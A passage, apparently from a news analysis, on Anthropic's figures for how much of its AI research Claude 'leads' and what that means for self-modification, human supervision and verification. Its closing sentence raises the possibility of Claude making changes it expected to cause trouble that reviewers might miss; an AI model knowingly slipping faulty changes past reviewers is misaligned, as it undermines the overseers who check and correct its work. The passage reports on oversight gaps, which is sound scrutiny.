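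In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is more relevant to self-modification because leading work involves deciding what to do next as well as writing code. But people still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. Much of this research also goes into building later models, so it does not necessarily change the system that does the work.

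The computer scientist Zitong Yang told Schlak in June that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that verification is the main obstacle to autonomous systems. The September figure suggests that Claude has since taken over some of these decisions. Neither of Anthropic's percentages measures how many faulty changes its reviewers caught, or how many of the faulty changes Claude had expected to cause trouble.
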